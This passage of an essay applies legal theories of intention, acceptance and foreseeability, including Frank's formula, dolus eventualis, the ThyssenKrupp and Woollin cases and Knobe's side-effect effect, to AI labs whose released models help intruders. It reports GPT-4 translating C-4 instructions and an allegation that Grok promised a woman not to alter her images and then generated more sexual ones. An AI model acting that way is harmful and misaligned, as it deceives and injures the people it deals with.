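English law avoids this result through oblique intention, and Ashton adds a formal version. Suppose that an agent directly intends one result by doing *a*. It obliquely intends a separate side effect if either of these probabilities, by its own estimate, is greater than a threshold C between 0 and 1:

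- the probability that the side effect occurs if the agent does *a*;
- the probability that the side effect occurs if the agent does *a* and achieves the result it directly intends.

The second condition covers unreliable plans. If a bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But they will certainly be dead if the owner collects his insurance, and the bomb's unreliability should not excuse him. Similarly, if a lab thinks its model has only a 5% chance of becoming popular, but is sure that intruders will use it if it does, the lab obliquely intends the break-ins.

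Ashton's conditions do not include utility, so a court can apply them without knowing what the defendant wanted. Labs A and B both forecast six added intrusions a year. If these happen independently, the chance of at least one is 99.75%, so both labs obliquely intend that somebody will suffer an intrusion, even with the probability threshold C set at 0.99. Under hosting, which averages one added intrusion a year, the chance is 63%. The definition uses the agent's own probabilities, so it cannot be applied to Lab C, which made no forecast.

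This definition is broad enough to cover both Lab A, which sells a useful product, and the bomber, who blows up an aircraft. The result also depends on how the harm is described, since any particular hospital has only a tiny chance of suffering one of the six intrusions. Ashton acknowledges that the definition may also cover a surgeon who is certain to injure a patient during a life-saving operation, and that something other than a theory of intention has to excuse her.

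### Frank's formula

The removal test sets the probability of harm to zero, whereas a formula that the German criminal lawyer Reinhard Frank proposed around 1890 sets it to one. Under Frank's formula, people who thought a harm was possible but not certain count as having intended it if they would have acted even had they been certain of it.

To apply this to Lab A, we need to know how much the lab cares about intrusions. Suppose it counts each one as a cost of *w* million dollars. Publishing is then worth 6 − 6*w* million dollars, which is positive whenever *w* is below 1. If Lab A is already sure of the six intrusions, its conduct is enough to answer Frank's question, because it published knowing they would happen.

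Frank's formula makes more of a difference when a lab faces a small chance of a large harm, because it separates a lab that would publish only if the harm were unlikely from one that would publish even if it were certain. Suppose Lab A sees a 90% chance of no intrusions and a 10% chance of 60, so the average is still six. If *w* is 0.15, publishing is worth $5.1m on average, so the lab publishes. It would not publish if it were certain of 60 intrusions, because it would lose $3m. If *w* is 0.05, it would publish even if it were certain of 60, because it would still make $3m.

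A lab that would go ahead with a release even if it were certain of the harm accepts that harm in one sense, since it would knowingly exchange six intrusions for $6m. But accepting a harm in this sense is not enough to show intent. A health ministry that vaccinates ten million people is certain that a few of them will have a severe reaction, and nobody thinks it intends those reactions. Anyone who gives a harm finite weight will accept it for a large enough benefit, so if acceptance were sufficient for intention, only agents who refuse to make trade-offs would be innocent.

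A better indication is how large *w* is, compared with what the harm costs its victims, and whether it affects the lab's choices. If an intrusion again costs its victims $600,000, a lab with a *w* of 0.6 counts their losses in full, while a lab with a *w* of 0.05 counts a twelfth of them. Both prefer publishing to no release, so Frank's formula puts them together. They part ways once hosting is an option, which is worth 5 − *w*:

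| Cost the lab puts on each intrusion | Publishing | Hosting | No release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05m | $5.7m | $4.95m | 0 | publish |
| $0.6m | $2.4m | $4.4m | 0 | host |
| $1.5m | −$3m | $3.5m | 0 | host |
| $6m | −$30m | −$1m | 0 | no release |

Publishing beats hosting only if *w* is below 0.2. A lab that publishes when it could have hosted therefore shows that it values preventing each intrusion at less than $200,000, unless it sees some other advantage in publishing. This is a reason to criticise how the lab weighs other people's losses, but it does not show that the lab wanted those losses.

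Frank's formula can also be too lenient. German lawyers have long discussed a man at a fairground who bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a stallholder's hand. If he were certain of hitting her instead, he would not shoot, because he would lose the bet. Under the formula he therefore lacks intent, although he may care nothing about her. Similarly, a lab that would refuse to release a model certain to cause a disaster would have a high *w*, even if it refused only because the lawsuits would bankrupt it.

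### Evidence of a choice nobody made

Each of these tests depends on a choice that nobody has observed. Lab A decided in a world with intruders, and no one can watch it decide in a world without them. Its managers can say what they would have done, but they may be lying or may not know. The trial judge in *Moloney*, an English murder case that Ashton quotes, told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, so they had to infer his intention from what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

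An experimenter can sometimes run the counterfactual when the agent is software. Ward and colleagues define a behavioural version of intention, which is tested by guaranteeing an outcome in advance and checking whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the far right, so it had not been trying to get the coin.

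The change made in a counterfactual test can affect more than the outcome being tested. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the counterfactual definition of intention implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise what it was translating, or tipped the balance between being helpful and being harmless. An interviewer who asks a lab's managers whether they would have released a model without intruders has the same difficulty, because the managers can infer from the question which answer is safe.

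When a counterfactual cannot be tested, an observer can infer an agent's intention from its choice. A model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assigns starting probabilities to the desires an agent might have, works out what each would lead the agent to do, and keeps those that fit what it did. The model's predictions correlated closely with the average judgements of 100 people about 11 trolley problems (R = 0.97). People were most inclined to infer an intention to kill when the agent saved no more lives than he took, or when he killed his own brother. The experiment did not test whether people's judgements of intention were correct, and the model's inferences depend a good deal on the starting probabilities.

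Counterfactual tests matter especially for a release, because publication by itself is poor evidence of intent. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab has a 10% chance of being like Lab B and a 90% chance of being like Lab A. Both would publish, so after publication the chance that the lab is like Lab B is still 10%.

The options a lab rejects can be much more informative. Suppose someone offered the lab a free filter that would stop most intruders without affecting lawful users. A lab like B would refuse it 90% of the time, to protect its income. A lab like A would refuse it 5% of the time, perhaps because its engineers were busy. If the lab refused, the chance that it is like Lab B would rise from 10% to 67%. The evidence is this strong only because the filter does not affect lawful users. Turning down hosting would be weaker evidence, since Lab A also has a reason to do that.

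Ashton goes further and treats a passed-over alternative as sufficient for what he calls implicit aim. On his definition, an agent directly intends a result it could foresee causing if it had another action available that it thought was less likely to cause that result. He thinks courts apply this reasoning in practice when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But Lab A could have hosted the model, so by this definition it would directly intend the break-ins, just like a lab whose income depends on them. Passing over a safer option shows that an agent gave a harm little weight, but only sometimes shows that it was aiming at the harm.

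Earlier choices are useful when only one thing changed. If a bank stopped handling the intruders' payments and the lab withdrew its model a month later, that comes close to the removal test. If the lab had kept the model up at a loss, it must have had some other motive. Such clean comparisons are rare because a lab makes only a few major releases, and the model, the market and the managers may all have changed between them.

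A commitment made in advance turns a hypothetical question into a prediction. A lab might announce, before testing, that it will host its model if the forecast is above three added intrusions a year. If the forecast is six and it hosts, outsiders have seen it give up money to prevent harm. If the forecast is two, they have learned less, because the condition for hosting was not met, but they can still look at how the lab prepared. Ashton cites the legal scholar Gregory Klass, who points out that people who really think a condition may or may not be met adapt their behaviour accordingly, and that this shows how likely they think they are to act. A lab that seriously thought it might have to host would have reserved some servers. Mistral's promise to publish Large 4's weights by a set date was a commitment of the opposite sort.

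Commitments are better evidence of how much weight a lab gives to harm than of its aims. Lab D could keep a promise to host the model if its forecast exceeded a set level, yet still hope for as many paying intruders as that limit allowed. Its advertising and the filters it rejected would show more about whether it is courting them. Lab C has no forecast, so its most useful commitment would have been a public promise to complete the misuse test before release. Cancelling the test would then have broken that promise, and outsiders would have known to ask why.

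## Tests of the developer's attitude to harm

Attitude-based tests depend on how a lab's staff regarded the harm in the circumstances they actually faced, whereas counterfactual tests depend on what the lab would have done in hypothetical ones. The staff may have worked towards the harm, accepted it, trusted that it would not happen, or not cared.

### Three marks of intention

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partly worked-out plans. Someone who intends a result has to find a way to bring it about, drop other plans that would prevent it, and change course if their efforts start to fail. Someone who merely expects a result does none of this. Bratman's terror bomber, for instance, has to reject a useful troop movement if it would prompt the enemy to evacuate the civilians he means to kill. A bomber who only expects civilians to die can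 order the same movement without undermining his plan.

Each of the three marks gives an assessor a question about a release:

1. Did anyone at the lab work on how to bring the misuse about? They might have written a guide to running the model without leaving traces on a victim's network.
2. Did the lab turn down an otherwise attractive plan because it would have reduced misuse? It might have refused a cheaper payment company because that company checks customers' identities.
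3. Did staff adjust the product when misuse fell? Suppose an antivirus update blocks most of the exploits that the model writes. If engineers retrain the model to get round the update because intruders have complained, they are steering towards break-ins.

These questions work well for Lab D, which courts both intruders and lawful users. The removal test did not detect its interest in intruders, but its advertising to them already answers the first question. The questions also help with Lab B, whose managers say they wanted only the intruders' advance payments. If the exploits stop working, customers will stop renewing their support contracts. Whatever the managers wanted in March, if they then have the exploits repaired, they are making break-ins succeed as a means of earning renewals.

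An assessor needs to know why a developer made a change, because penetration testers also want exploits that work. A fix made after a bank's security team complains suggests a different motive from the same fix made after revenue from anonymous customers drops. There is less to observe once a lab has published its weights, because it cannot adjust the copies people already have. The evidence then has to come from its documentation, support work and next model.

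Lab A shows none of the three marks, yet it published expecting six more intrusions a year.

### Accepting a harm or trusting that it won't happen

In German and Italian criminal law, people act with *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intention, if they see that their act may cause harm they are not aiming at and accept that harm if it comes. In conscious negligence, a person also sees the possible harm but does not accept it. In both countries, this difference can decide whether a killing is intentional or negligent homicide. The *Model Penal Code* would usually treat both states of mind as recklessness.

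The best-known recent German case began in 2016, when two men raced their cars through central Berlin and one of them hit and killed another driver. The BGH, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, finds intent if the offender recognises death as a possible and not entirely remote consequence of his actions, and approves of it or at least resigns himself to it for the sake of his goal. He can meet the second condition even if he is indifferent to the death or would prefer it not to happen. He is only consciously negligent if he does not agree to the death and trusts "seriously and not only vaguely" that it will not occur.

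A Berlin court convicted both men of murder in 2017, but the BGH (2018) overturned the convictions. It held that the offender must already have the intention when he commits the act that causes the death. It also held that a driver's awareness of danger to himself is evidence against intention, since he probably does not accept his own death. After a retrial, the BGH (2020) upheld the murder conviction of the driver who had hit the other car. A driver who accepts the kind of crash that actually happens has conditional intention, even if he also foresaw but did not accept other crashes that were more dangerous to himself. A lab might similarly dread an attack on a national bank, which would bring ruinous lawsuits, while accepting thefts from small firms that will never trace them to its model.

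Germany's Constitutional Court (BVerfG) found in 2022 that this definition was precise enough to be constitutional, although legal scholars criticise it and its boundaries are somewhat unclear. The unclear boundaries matter for developers because the definition depends on the difference between serious and vague trust. A lab whose testers spent a month failing to get working exploits from its model has a serious basis for trusting that intruders will fail too, whereas a lab that relies on nothing having gone wrong last time may only be hoping so.

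### The ThyssenKrupp fire

Italy's Supreme Court considered how to prove acceptance in a case about a company's safety decisions. On the night of 5 December 2007, a fire broke out at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin. According to the Corte di Cassazione (2014), a steel strip had rubbed against the machinery for several minutes, and the sparks lit oil and paper on the floor. The flames burst a hose of pressurised oil, which sent out a cloud of fire 12 metres wide. It killed seven workers, some of whom had approached with short-range extinguishers.

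The company was about to close the plant, and the chief executive had twice postponed spending on fire safety there. He had warnings, as a fire had destroyed another of the group's plants in 2006 and engineers working for its insurer had recommended an automatic system to detect and put out fires. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with intentional homicide and five other managers with negligent homicide despite foreseeing the deaths. The trial court convicted them all as charged, but the appeal court reduced the chief executive's conviction to negligent homicide. The prosecutor appealed, arguing that the chief executive had accepted the risk of deadly fires.

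The Supreme Court rejected this argument because people who are merely careless also accept risks. Someone who speeds down a crowded street knows that it is dangerous, but we do not normally say that he has accepted killing a pedestrian. For conditional intention, the court required a person to have clearly pictured the harmful event, weighed it against his goal, and decided to go ahead even if it meant causing that event. It listed eleven kinds of evidence and said that there might be more in other cases. The table applies them to Lab A, which forecast the intrusions, and Lab C, which has the same finances but cancelled its misuse test.

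| Evidence of acceptance | Lab A | Lab C |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct itself, such as the weapon used and the part of the body hit | Published weights that it cannot recall | Same |
| How far the conduct fell below the required standard of care | Tested for misuse but passed over a safer option | Also released without the test |
| Personality, history and past experience | Unknown; break-ins after an earlier release would count | Same |
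| How long the conduct lasted and whether it was repeated | Planned, not impulsive | Same |
| What the person did afterwards | Unknown; prompt help for victims would count against acceptance | Same |
| The goal, and whether the harm makes sense as its price | Gained $1m over hosting, for five more intrusions | Gained $1m, but never estimated the price |
| How probable the person thought the harm was | At least one intrusion almost certain | No estimate |
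| Whether the person would also suffer from it | Little, since victims bear the losses | Same |
| Whether the underlying activity was lawful | Lawful business | Same |
| Hope or other feelings, and the reasons for them | No basis for expecting no intrusions | Depends on why it cancelled the test |
| Frank's formula: whether the person would have acted even if certain of the harm | Published while almost certain | Unknown |

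The court considered Frank's formula practically decisive when there is reliable evidence of what the person would have done, but noted that sometimes even that person could not say. It gave hope itself little weight, although the reasons behind it may be informative. If a court still has doubts after considering everything, it must choose negligence, provided the law punishes it.

On this basis, the court decided that the chief executive had been consciously negligent. The group had begun a determined campaign against fires, and nothing suggested that a senior manager would knowingly defy it and risk another disaster. The plant's director had the plant cleaned up before each of the chief executive's visits, which gave him a false impression of its condition. He seems to have wrongly believed that workers would keep controlling the small fires that broke out regularly. The court also found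 it artificial to attribute to him a different state of mind from that of colleagues who had taken part in the same decisions. The criminal case ended in 2016, according to *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp* (Aimi, 2017).

Some of this reasoning would be too generous to an AI developer. Almost every large lab has a published safety policy, and if that counts as evidence that its managers would not accept harm, the policy protects them even when they ignore it. The argument based on the cleaned-up plant is better because it concerns what the chief executive saw. But the cleanup also shows how employees can keep bad news from the person whose state of mind matters most.

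Lab A's forecast takes it beyond conditional intention. When someone considers a result certain or highly probable, Italian courts normally infer intention from that knowledge alone. Italian lawyers call this *dolo diretto*, which is close to oblique intention in English law. The indicators matter more when the forecast is low. If Lab A had expected only a one-in-five chance of a single serious intrusion, minutes showing that its managers had compared the victims' likely losses with the extra $1m, and chosen the money, would be strong evidence of acceptance.

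Those minutes would also show that the managers had thought carefully about the victims. A lab that never made the comparison would leave much less evidence of acceptance, although it had treated the victims with less care. The court's requirement of a clear picture therefore favours Lab C, which can say that it never had one. Lab C has a weaker position under the German definition, because managers can recognise a possible harm without forecasting it. If they knew that models like theirs help intruders, they would have to show a serious reason for trusting that this one would not. They cannot use the results of a test they cancelled, and if they cancelled it to avoid the results, that raises the separate problem of wilful blindness.

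### Indifference

The German definition puts a person who regrets the harm but thinks the goal is worth it in the same category as one who does not care whether the harm happens. Only the first person has weighed the harm and accepted it.

In some common-law countries, a reckless killing can be murder if it shows what the *Model Penal Code* calls "extreme indifference to the value of human life". In *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a Pennsylvania case from 1946, a teenager put one cartridge in a revolver, held it against a friend's side and pulled the trigger three times, killing him. The teenager said that he had not expected the gun to fire, but the state's supreme court upheld his conviction for murder. Although he had nothing against his friend, the killing was so serious because he had exposed the friend to a large risk of death for no good reason.

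A lab usually has a better reason to release a model than someone has to play a game with a revolver, and most intrusions do not kill anyone. The comparison is closest when a lab refuses a precaution that would take almost no effort. Suppose a hospital warns the lab that a sample program in the model's documentation shuts down one type of ventilator, and asks the lab to delete it. If the lab has no use for the program but leaves it there because nobody can be bothered to remove it, its managers are gravely at fault even if they do not want anyone to die.

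In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson explains why indifference matters. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way I won't resent the accident. Strawson thinks resentment responds to the quality of a person's will towards others, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference their conduct shows. This makes indifference a wrong in its own right, rather than a weak form of wanting someone to be hurt.

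A lab's attitude to harm can be expressed as *w*, the cost in millions of dollars that it assigns to each intrusion. *w* is zero for an indifferent lab, negative for a lab that wants intrusions for their own sake, and positive for a lab that accepts them reluctantly because it expects to gain more than they cost. An indifferent lab passes the removal test and shows none of Bratman's marks, since it neither needs the harm nor works towards it. The evidence of its indifference is that it will not spend anything to prevent harm. Lab A's choice shows only that its *w* is low, not that it is zero.

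### Inferring attitudes from choices

Economists use the term revealed preference for what people's choices show about how they value things. Given the earlier comparison with hosting, Lab A's decision to publish makes sense only if it counts each intrusion as costing less than $0.2m.

This test is more useful when a lab has said publicly how much it cares about harm. Suppose Lab A announces that it counts every intrusion at its full cost to the victims, $600,000. By that standard, publishing the model is worth $2.4m to the lab and hosting it is worth $4.4m. If the lab publishes, it has chosen an option that is $2m worse by its own account. An assessor can ask the lab to explain the $2m difference without calling the announcement a lie.

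The lab may have a good answer, because the inference rests on several assumptions:

- The lab believed these forecasts when it decided. If it expected publication to add only two intrusions, publishing would be the better choice at any cost below $1m each, and its announcement could be sincere.
- The figures include everything it valued. If it thought that independent research on the weights was worth another $2m or more, it could publish and still count each intrusion at $600,000.
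- Hosting was a real option. A lab that could not obtain enough servers reveals nothing by failing to host.
- Each intrusion matters equally to it. A lab might ignore small thefts but spend heavily to prevent an attack on a hospital.
- The choice reflects a consistent set of values. This is doubtful for a company, where one department may write the announcement and another may make the decision.

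Several choices together can narrow the estimate. If Lab A had earlier paid $300,000 for a filter that it expected to prevent two intrusions, it must have valued preventing each one at $150,000 or more. Combined with its decision to publish, this puts *w* between 0.15 and 0.2. If it had instead paid $1m for the same filter, the two decisions would imply incompatible values of *w*, and the assessor would have to find out why. The lab might have new managers, or it might have bought the filter mainly to reassure customers.

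The same method can help assess Lab C. Suppose that before cancelling the test, its managers thought the model was equally likely to be harmless or harmful. A harmless model would add no intrusions, while a harmful one would add 12 if published and two if hosted. Publishing would still add six on average. Suppose also that the test would have cost $50,000 and given a reliable answer.

A test is useful to the lab only if the result could change its decision. If the model proved harmful, publishing would be worth 6 − 12*w* and hosting 5 − 2*w*, so the lab would switch to hosting only if *w* were above 0.1, or $100,000 per intrusion. A lab that counted each intrusion at $150,000 would gain $0.5m by switching. Since there is an even chance that the model will prove harmful, that lab should pay up to $250,000 for the test. A lab that counted each intrusion at less than $100,000 would publish whatever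 the result, so it would see the test as a waste of money.

Cancelling a $50,000 test to save money and then publishing the model suggests that Lab C either gave little weight to the harm from intrusions or was already confident that its model was harmless. The managers may instead have feared that a bad result would be used against them in court. The cancellation would then be weaker evidence of how much they cared about victims, because they were avoiding legal risk as well as the cost of the test.

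### How the harm affects the assessor

Even with good evidence, assessors may judge an attitude differently because they know it led to harm. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second version is identical except that the programme helps the environment.

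Most people who read about the harm (82%) said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about the benefit (77%) said that he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said that he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said that he had not done this intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference might explain the answers about intention.

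The finding has held up well in replications with other stories, languages and groups of people, which Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler cite in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* Researchers still disagree about what it means. Some think the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral. Others think people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. If the second view is right, people should stop calling the harm intentional once they have another way to blame him. Lindauer and Southwood reported in 2021 that people tended to agree with a statement that he had not harmed the environment intentionally, but had done it knowingly and deserved blame.

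Sytsma and colleagues suspected that people had agreed with that statement only in order to blame the chairman. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not and responsible or not. About 52% ranked highest the statement that the chairman had acted intentionally and was responsible, and only 21% the statement that he was responsible but had not acted intentionally. This is evidence against the view that people call the harm intentional merely to avoid excusing him, although it comes from a small online sample. McGuire (2014) argues that people may use these concepts this way only when they consider hypothetical cases, which would make the effect less of a worry for someone investigating a real release.

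The effect may extend to judgments of what a developer knew. *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues, 2022) reviews research finding that people are readier to say someone knew about a result when it violated a norm. An assessor who starts from a damaging break-in could therefore overestimate both the lab's knowledge and its intention. As a precaution, someone who has not been told about the damage could first read the lab's forecasts and minutes and write down what its managers expected and which options they rejected.

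Assessors can also apply Knobe's comparison to their own case. Suppose Lab A's minutes mention that publication will help some firms repair their software, and that this played no part in the decision. Few people would say the lab intentionally protected those firms. If the minutes treat the intrusions the same way, an assessor who says the lab intentionally caused them is responding to the harm, not to a difference in the lab's aims. The assessor may still be right to blame the lab, because the intrusions were a reason not to publish, and ignoring that reason is a fault even if the lab never intended anyone to break in.

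## When misuse counts as foreseeable

A developer that neither wanted nor accepted any break-ins may still be responsible for them if they were foreseeable. People use "foreseeable" to refer to three different things: what the developer did foresee, which oblique intention and recklessness depend on; what a reasonable developer in its position would have foreseen, which negligence depends on; and how likely the harm was, which affects how much care the developer should take.

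Lab C shows why it helps to distinguish what a developer forecast, what a reasonable developer would have forecast, and how likely the harm was. Lab C made no forecast because it cancelled its misuse test. But if Lab A reached its forecast by ordinary methods, a reasonable developer in Lab C's position would also have expected about six additional intrusions. The intrusions were equally likely whether or not anyone at Lab C had thought about them.

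### Foreseeable but unlikely harm

A harm can be foreseeable without being probable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman on the road outside. Balls had cleared the fence about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee that one might eventually hit somebody. But the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the club had not been negligent, because a reasonable club could disregard such a small risk.

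The result was different in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), where a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour and the oil caught fire. The judges accepted that the chance of a fire had been small, but they held the ship's operator liable because the ship's engineer should have recognised the risk, the damage could be enormous, and he had no good reason to let the leak continue.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* summarizes American law on civil wrongs. Courts often follow it but do not have to. Section 3 lists three main factors for deciding whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of preventing it. Suppose a lab foresees a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that its model will enable a $2bn attack on a power grid. The attack will probably never happen, but the average loss is $2m a year. If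 a $100,000 filter would halve the chance, it would reduce that average loss by $1m a year, and the lab would be careless not to buy it.

### Virtual certainty and the problem of scale

English courts require much more than foreseeability before they treat an unwanted harm as intended. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to seriously hurt the child. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder.

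The House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter, because referring to a substantial risk blurs the line between intention and recklessness. Where a killer did not aim at death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to result from what he did, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he appreciated this.

This test works well for one man and one baby, but it gives strange results for a product with millions of users. Suppose a hosted model has 10 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of gravely misusing it in a given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 99.995% (1 − 0.999999^10,000,000), and the average is ten a year.

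A developer that has done this calculation knows that serious misuse is virtually certain. If the test were read literally, a jury could find that the developer intended the harm, and could find the same of anyone who sells cars, ladders or kitchen knives to a whole country. Harm from nearly every mass release of a useful model would count as obliquely intended.

The literal reading also makes intention depend on the size of the company. If virtual certainty means 99%, the developer crosses the line at about 4.6 million users, even though it treats every user the same way. If a hundred companies served 100,000 users each, the public would suffer the same ten cases a year, but each company would face only a 9.5% chance of a grave misuse, so none would count as intending harm.

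English law partly avoids this problem. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated *Woollin* as a rule about evidence, so a jury that finds the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain may infer intention but does not have to. This discretion protects defendants who acted sensibly if juries use it well, but it gives a developer planning a release little guidance.

The *Restatement* addresses the problem more directly. Under Section 1, people intend a result if they act with the purpose of producing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. The commentary would limit the substantial-certainty test to harm that threatens a particular victim, or someone in a small group within a limited area. According to the commentary, the inference of intent is less persuasive as the victims become harder to identify, the period grows longer and the chain of causes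 more complicated.

Lab A's release is far outside those limits. The victims could be anywhere, the six intrusions happen over a year, and each depends on a stranger's decision. But the limits would not protect every release. If a gang named three hospitals that it would attack as soon as it could download the weights, and the lab believed the threat and published anyway, the lab would know roughly who would be hurt, when and by whom.

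In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons gives a moral reason for such limits. He argues that knowing an activity will hurt somebody is usually much less blameworthy than knowing an act will hurt a particular person. Many risks that are each justified should not add up to a knowing harm. A surgeon who operates on thousands of patients can be almost sure that one of them will die of a complication, but she has not knowingly killed anyone if each operation was worth its risk.

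This argument protects a developer only if the separate risks are justified, and it concerns intention, not carelessness. A court deciding whether the developer should have taken another precaution would still count the ten grave misuses in full. On the earlier figures, hosting would have saved victims $2m more than it cost Lab A. Unless lawful users would have lost more than $2m without the weights, publication was careless even though the lab did not intend the break-ins.

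### How to describe the harm

Lawyers can make almost any event seem foreseeable by describing it broadly, or unforeseeable by adding detail. For example, anyone could foresee that somebody would misuse a coding model, but not that a particular student would use it to lock up one clinic's records on a particular day. Courts limit this by asking separately whether the kind of harm, the way it happened, and the victim were foreseeable.

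A developer is usually liable only for a kind of harm it could have foreseen. *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961) concerned the same fire in Sydney Harbour as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, but involved a different claimant and different evidence. The trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. The wharf's owners lost because fire damage was different in kind from the fouling that spilled oil could foreseeably cause.

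The exact way harm happens matters much less than the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, which caused an explosion and burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. A lab that should have foreseen thefts from banks therefore gains little by showing that the thief tricked the model in a way its engineers had never seen.

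Courts have also asked whether the defendant could foresee danger to the person who was hurt. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train and he dropped a parcel of fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales some distance away, and the scales injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim because nothing about the parcel had suggested a danger to her. Danger to a victim can be foreseeable even if the defendant does not know who the victim will be. For example, a careless driver endangers every pedestrian on the street.

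The effect of these choices is easy to calculate for Lab A if we assume that one in ten of its added intrusions hits a hospital, that 5,000 hospitals are equally exposed, and that one in a hundred hospital intrusions kills one patient.

| Description of the harm | Average number a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| An added intrusion somewhere | 6 | 99.75% |
| An added intrusion at a hospital | 0.6 | 45% |
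| A patient's death after such an intrusion | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| An added intrusion at one particular hospital | 0.00012 | 0.012% |

The lab's lawyers will prefer the last description and the victims' lawyers the first. A sensible way to choose is to look at the precaution the lab failed to take. If it failed to filter exploit code, the assessor should ask whether intrusions in general were foreseeable, because a filter protects every possible victim. If the lab is accused of ignoring a warning about ventilators, the assessor should ask whether attacks on hospitals that use them were foreseeable. Deaths need separate attention even at 0.6%, because they are much worse than the average intrusion.

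### When another person commits the crime

An intruder's decision to misuse a model comes between its release and the damage. Older cases often held only the criminal liable when a deliberate crime intervened in this way. The *Restatement* is less favorable to defendants. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's key and address on a café table is careless because a burglar might find them.

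When an independent act also causes the harm, Section 34 limits the careless person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. If Lab A was careless because publication would help intruders, a break-in is clearly such a harm, and the intruder's guilt does not excuse the lab. The lab would not be liable if a customer used the coding model to write threatening letters to a neighbour, because that risk is not what made the release careless.

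English criminal law gives more weight to the other person's choice. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the dead man had made a free and informed decision. To convict a developer of an intruder's crime, a prosecutor would therefore usually have to rely on the separate rules about helping others commit crimes.

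A New York decision shows how hard it can be to establish foreseeability in a civil case. After a gunman carried out a racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022, survivors and victims' families sued several social media companies, alleging that addictive designs had helped to radicalise him. A trial judge let the claims proceed in 2024 and thought it too early to decide whether the gunman's crimes had broken the chain of causation, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Buffalo’s Mass-Murder Leads to a Wrong Section 230 Decision* (2024). The post calls the decision wrong and expresses doubt that it would survive an appeal.

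In November 2026, New York's highest court voted four to three to uphold an appeal court's dismissal of the claims. *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that the majority found the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the shooting was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the designs of Meta, Reddit, YouTube and some other platforms. The claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan failed because the plaintiffs had not identified the addictive features clearly enough. The dissenting judges would have let some claims continue, without deciding that the companies were liable.

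Judge Caitlin Halligan, who agreed with the result, distinguished users whom an addictive design harms directly from people whom those users later hurt. The families' lawyer objected that this could give the gunman a claim but not his victims. Victims of a computer intrusion would be in the same position as the Buffalo families, since they never used the model. But their injury would follow more directly, because an intruder can run a model's exploit against a victim's server within minutes, while a feed may influence what someone believes over months. A lawyer suing Lab A could also cite the lab's own forecast.

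### Altered images and *St. Clair v. xAI*

A pending American case concerns a hosted model that produces the harmful material itself. Political commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot Grok made and posted sexual images of her at users' request, including images based on a photograph of her at 14. Her nine claims include negligence, defective design and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI*.

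Her account of what happened after she complained is especially relevant to foreseeability. She says she told Grok she did not consent, and that it replied that it would not alter her images without consent but then produced many more. She also reported images to X, Musk's social media platform, which emailed her that it had found no violation. If this is true, the risk to her was no longer statistical, because she was a named victim who had described the harm before Grok produced the later images. However, a chatbot's reply does not show that any employee had read her complaint.

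Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" (quoted in Delouya, 2026, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). Even if he knew of none, a reasonable company might have expected them, and his statement doesn't cover images of adults. He also said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal because its operating principle is to obey the law. St. Clair's allegations, if true, contradict that claim about Grok's behavior, at least where the images were unlawful.

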